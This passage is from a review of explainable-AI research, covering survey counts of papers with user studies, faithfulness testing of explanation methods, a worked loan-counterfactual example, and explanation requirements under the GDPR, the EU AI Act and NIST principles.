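Newer reviews have counted how often researchers deal with these obstacles. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that the field developed methods before deciding what they were for.

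Of the explainability papers reviewed, 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. While 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, only 11 per cent included a study with users.

These figures come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. Errors of that size would not greatly change the finding that 77 per cent of papers present new methods, but they make the two figures of 11 per cent much less certain. If the model had wrongly found a user study in even one paper in 20, nearly half of the user studies it counted would be mistakes.

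Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The most common reason for choosing a method, given by 18 people, was that it was easy to implement or well documented. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users. Eight either hadn't checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

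Still, 26 of the 34 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. The researchers give two good reasons for caution: people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part, and practitioners sometimes praise methods they have misunderstood. But the methods may also be useful for modest purposes that don't need much theory. For example, a developer who sees an income attribution of 19,978 can tell that something is wrong with the data without a formal definition of explanation.

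In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and set different design goals for two groups. Goals for people with little knowledge of AI include responsible use, acceptance and usability. For data experts, who use machine learning in their work, the goals concern how well the system and the people using it perform. Mangold and colleagues found no user studies with the experts who build AI models, and they criticised the studies they reviewed for poor validation, standardisation and documentation.

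The two sets of goals are hard to separate. A loan officer with no knowledge of AI still has to make good decisions, and a data scientist may well refuse to use a badly designed tool. The goals could help a team decide what to measure, but they don't show that the two groups need different explanations.

### Which obstacles have eased

The table compares the early reviews with the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues. The last column is a judgment based on all the reviews in this section.

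| Obstacle | Saeed and Omlin, 2021 | Ali and colleagues, 2023 | Longo and colleagues, 2023 | Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | Has it eased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | Raised in 23 of 58 papers | No settled idea of an acceptable explanation | Disciplines use the same words differently | 11% of papers define their aim formally | No |
| No agreed evaluation | No correct answer to compare with | Unclear how to assess quality | No measures that work across studies | 15 of 34 practitioners can't check quality | More tools, but no agreement |
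| Few studies with people | More user experiments needed | Too little attention to users | 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals | 11% of papers | Unclear |
| Unfaithful or unstable explanations | Related inputs can mislead | Inconsistent and unstable results | Small changes to the input alter explanations | Tests of faithfulness conflict | Little |
| Trade-off with accuracy | Depends on the data | Transparent models can't handle complex tasks | Black boxes may gain little | No transparent version of many modern models | For some data |
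| User diversity | Tailor to expertise | Tailor to type of user | Let users personalise concepts | State who an explanation is for | Clearer goals, few tests |
| Link to trustworthiness | Explanations can persuade and mislead | Necessary but not enough | Sources contradict each other | "Helps trust" is too vague a claim | No |
| New model types | Too much focus on images and text | Generative models barely explored | Most methods don't suit generative models | Many papers on models' internal workings | More research, unproven use |

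Every review raises the problem of undefined terms. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) examined 183 publications for *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* and also list conceptual clarity among the main challenges. The problem affects results too. LIME, for example, requires someone to decide how close a variation must be to the original input to count as nearby. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has specified what this choice is supposed to mean for the explanation, so two teams can choose differently, get different attributions and have no way to settle which is better.

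They consider counterfactuals a good example of a clearly defined explanation, because anyone can check whether a proposed change would alter the output. This is an advantage over attributions, but a lender still has to decide which changes count as small and feasible.

Researchers now have many measures for evaluating explanations, but no agreed standard. Longo and colleagues mention a toolkit called Quantus that includes more than 30 measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe three ways to test whether a map that highlights parts of an image is faithful: scrambling the model's settings, changing the highlighted parts, or training a new model without them. A method can pass one test and fail another, so its developers can truthfully report a pass without mentioning the failure.

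Explanations are still unreliable when a model's inputs depend on each other, a problem that Saeed and Omlin described in 2021. In the loan example, the counterfactual told the applicant to reach an income of 54,000, assuming that the debt ratio would stay at 30 per cent. But if the ratio is yearly debt payments divided by income, the applicant pays 12,000 a year, and earning more lowers the ratio. At an income of 48,000 the ratio is 25 per cent, so the score is 30 + 24 + 6 − 15 = 45, which is enough for approval. The counterfactual was faithful to the formula but overstated the necessary raise by 6,000. Personalising the letter wouldn't fix this, because the method would still treat the inputs as independent.

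The trade-off between accuracy and readability has become less of an obstacle for some kinds of data. Saeed and Omlin reported that complicated models aren't necessarily more accurate when the data is structured and its features are meaningful, as in a loan application. A lender should therefore compare a readable formula with a black box before adopting methods to explain the black box. There is little such choice with large language models because nobody knows how to build one that people can read directly, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note.

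The reviews still disagree about how explainability relates to trustworthiness. Longo and colleagues found that some sources treat trustworthiness as the goal of explainable AI, while others treat explainable AI as one part of trustworthiness. The second view is common in policy. Kowald and colleagues list transparency and explainability together as one of six requirements for trustworthy AI, alongside human oversight, fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability.

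Ali and colleagues' claim that explainability is always necessary is doubtful. Saeed and Omlin accept that people can do without explanations when mistakes aren't serious or when a system has been tested thoroughly, as with machines that sort post by postcode. Good test results might give a loan officer enough reason to trust a model's predictions, but a refused applicant couldn't learn from them whether the lender had used the wrong income. The need for an explanation therefore depends on what the person has to do.

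Research on new types of model has grown the most. In 2023 Ali and colleagues described explaining generative models as an unexplored area. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31 per cent concerned concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of ideas that people recognise, and 19 per cent concerned mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. Some papers concerned both.

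It is less clear that this research helps users. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models, have done worse than simpler methods at steering what models do. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work from their criticism if it aims only to advance scientific understanding, which seems fair, but a list of concepts inside a chatbot is of little use to a loan applicant.

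### How rare studies with people are

One obstacle is that few papers on explainable AI report evaluating explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest reported a human evaluation, or 0.7 per cent of the original total.

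The search probably missed many studies. It matched titles and abstracts in which "human" or "user" was followed almost immediately by a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list didn't include "study" or "participants". The search would therefore have missed abstracts with phrases such as "we conducted a user study with 200 participants" or "we asked 50 doctors to compare two explanations".

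*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* also reports difficulty in searching for user studies. The search term "users" excluded too many relevant papers, so the reviewers searched for words such as "understandable" and "trust" instead, then read the papers to find out which had involved people. They ended up with 73 user studies after excluding those that covered image data, robots or chatbots and those that didn't compare an explanation with a different one or with none.

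Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, which is hard to reconcile with a count of only 128 across every field. Their first screening, by title and abstract, left 1,346 papers that seemed to describe user studies of working AI systems. They excluded 967 because they weren't about healthcare. Of the 274 healthcare papers they checked closely, 82 (30 per cent) met all their criteria.

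If 30 per cent of the other 967 papers also qualified, there would be about 290 more user studies, for a total of around 370. That is nearly three times as many as Suh and colleagues found, even though Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded experiments with simulated AI. The estimate is rough because papers in other fields may qualify more or less often. The 65 studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed can't simply be added to the 73 and the 82, because some studies may appear in more than one review.

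The larger number would still be only 2 per cent of 18,254. But that denominator is too broad, because not all those papers claimed to make AI understandable to people. The search included any paper with "XAI" in its title or abstract, or a word such as "transparent" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". It would have included papers that don't need an experiment on whether people understand an explanation, such as a policy paper calling for transparent AI or a chemistry paper that used SHAP to find out which properties make a material strong.

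Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some scientific papers don't need a user study, but think these are a small minority. They also found that some of the 253 papers were off topic, and removing the same share from the total left the result at 0.7 per cent. This adjustment is probably too small, because papers whose abstracts mention user evaluation are more likely to be about explanations than papers that mention XAI in passing.

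A paper that only offers a faster way to calculate exactly the same SHAP values may not need its own experiment, because it could rely on earlier studies of how people understand them. A paper can't rely on those studies if it introduces a new kind of explanation.

The shares are much higher in counts of narrower sets of papers. The table includes earlier reviews as described by Suh and colleagues, Mangold and colleagues, and Longo and colleagues.

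| Papers examined | Number | Share with a user evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 23 | 0% |
| Explainable reinforcement learning | 25 | 32% |
| A review by Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 | 59% |
| Counterfactual explanations | 127 | 28% |
| Leading AI conferences (Nauta and colleagues) | 300 | About 20% |
| Three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 617 | 11% |
| All papers in the Scopus search | 18,254 | 0.7% |

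Among papers mainly about explanations, the share that include user studies therefore seems more likely to be between a tenth and a third than 0.7 per cent. That share probably depends on where researchers publish, since user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction than at those on machine learning. It's impossible to tell from these figures whether the share has risen, because each review chose its papers differently.

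Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their methods with people. So the shortage is real, but "fewer than 1 per cent" exaggerates it. *XAI Evaluation Metrics Taxonomies Concepts and Applications* (2023) reports that about 884 of 6,122 articles on explainable AI, or 14 per cent, included measures of explainability. That figure could also mislead, because a measure of explainability can be a calculation that involves no people.

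The quality of the studies may be a bigger problem than their number. Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted didn't report how many people took part, and others involved only two or three experts. Many asked participants whether they found something explainable, or compared an explanation with an obviously worse one. Such studies couldn't show, for example, whether an explanation suits loan officers better than loan applicants.

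Small studies are also hard to combine because they use different measures. Of the 73 user studies in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, only 19 used an evaluation framework that another study in the review also used. Suppose one team finds that counterfactuals improve applicants' quiz scores, and another finds that attributions make loan officers more satisfied. Nobody could conclude from this that applicants need counterfactuals and officers need attributions, because the teams measured different things.

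### What laws and standards ask for

Ali and colleagues consider the gap between legal requirements and technical tools an obstacle. Developers may also pay little attention to the law, since only three of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave regulatory compliance as a goal of their explanations. The main legal texts mention the recipient of an explanation but give little guidance on how to tell whether that person has understood it.

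| Text | Who receives the information | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person whose data is used | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Enough transparency to interpret its output and use it properly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision harms | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements |
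| NIST's "meaningful" principle | The intended audience | An explanation they can understand |

Early reviews often described the law as clearer than it was. Saeed and Omlin wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created a right to an explanation. The passage they link to is a recital, a nonbinding introductory text that helps people interpret the law. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, wording that leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

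The EU's highest court reduced that leeway in February 2025, in the case about the refused mobile phone contract, where Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer's credit. The court held that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the information has to be concise and intelligible. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

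This ruling excludes the worst explanations but doesn't establish which of the others is best. A list of attributions could plausibly meet the requirement, even though it might lead the applicant to cut their debt ratio to the average of 20 per cent and be refused again. A counterfactual could also meet it, even though it wouldn't tell the applicant how much each input counted.

The regulation also doesn't require companies to personalise explanations. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. A lender could therefore write one letter for all its applicants and test it on them. It would have to reconsider the letter if many applicants were children or read the language poorly.

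The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and the people affected by that use. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to have instructions that deployers can understand. If a bank uses such a system, its customers have no claim under this article.

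Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects and be based on the output of a high-risk system. Most kinds of high-risk system are covered, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the article also covers decisions in which a person plays a real part, such as when a loan officer considers an applicant's score and refuses the loan. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

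Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define the high-risk category, which that article depends on. Applicants might therefore find the right difficult to use in the meantime. They can still rely on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

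The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. Under the "meaningful" principle, explanations should be understandable to their intended audience. NIST recognises that developers and people affected by a system may need different explanations, and that a person's needs may change with experience. Under another principle, explanations should accurately reflect how the system produced its output, so a simple explanation that misrepresents the model would fail that principle. The principles are voluntary and don't set a minimum level of understanding or accuracy.

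These texts give decent support for tailoring explanations to people's roles. A bank needs to know when a scoring model tends to fail, and an applicant needs to know why it produced a low score. The texts give much weaker support for personalisation, because an explanation can be meaningful to its audience without using data about the individual reader.

The vagueness may be partly deliberate, since one law has to cover loans, job applications and medical devices. But a lender could turn the law's wording into a test by giving its letter to 100 applicants and asking what data it used, what counted against them most, and whether a debt ratio of 20 per cent would have been enough for approval. If 40 of them got the last answer wrong, the lender would have a specific problem to fix, whether or not the letter met the legal standard.

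### Tests or the observation that users differ

Reviewers who recommend tailoring mostly base their case on differences between users. Ali and colleagues make this case most clearly, writing that each user needs a different level of explanation to understand a system and matching groups of users with the properties each is likely to want. But they support the claim that specialists and ordinary users need different levels by citing Miller's survey of the social sciences, from which they conclude that a good explanation is concise, socially acceptable and contrastive. A concise explanation might suit nearly every user, so this conclusion supports improving the explanation everyone gets at least as well as it supports tailoring.

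Most direct comparisons between tailored and other explanations came after Ali and colleagues ended their search in 2022, so they can't fairly be blamed for missing them. But readers may assume that a recommendation in a review of 410 articles is supported by the findings of all 410. Most of those articles proposed methods, defined concepts or surveyed other work, and couldn't have tested tailoring.

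Reviews can also make a claim look better established by repeating it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues write that Saeed and Omlin identified varied user needs and the balance between accuracy and complexity as the main barriers. But in Saeed and Omlin's table, 9 papers raise the first issue and 5 the second, while 23 call for better definitions and measures. The number of papers isn't a perfect guide to importance, but someone who read only the summary would think that varied user needs were the field's main problem.

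Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to say what they are explaining and to whom, and then test whether the explanation helps those people with a particular task. This is a more modest request than tailoring. They also want systems to take account of users' roles, mainly because users differ in what they can do. For example, a developer can retrain a model, while a doctor may only be able to report that it has ignored a safety rule. That is a good reason to give them different controls, but both might understand the same explanation of the model's mistake.

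One checklist for new papers includes whether an experiment could prove the main claim wrong. The general claim that users need different explanations is hard to refute, because any two people differ in some way. A lender could test and potentially refute a more specific claim, such as that applicants understand a refusal better from a letter written for their level of financial knowledge than from the best single letter written for all applicants.
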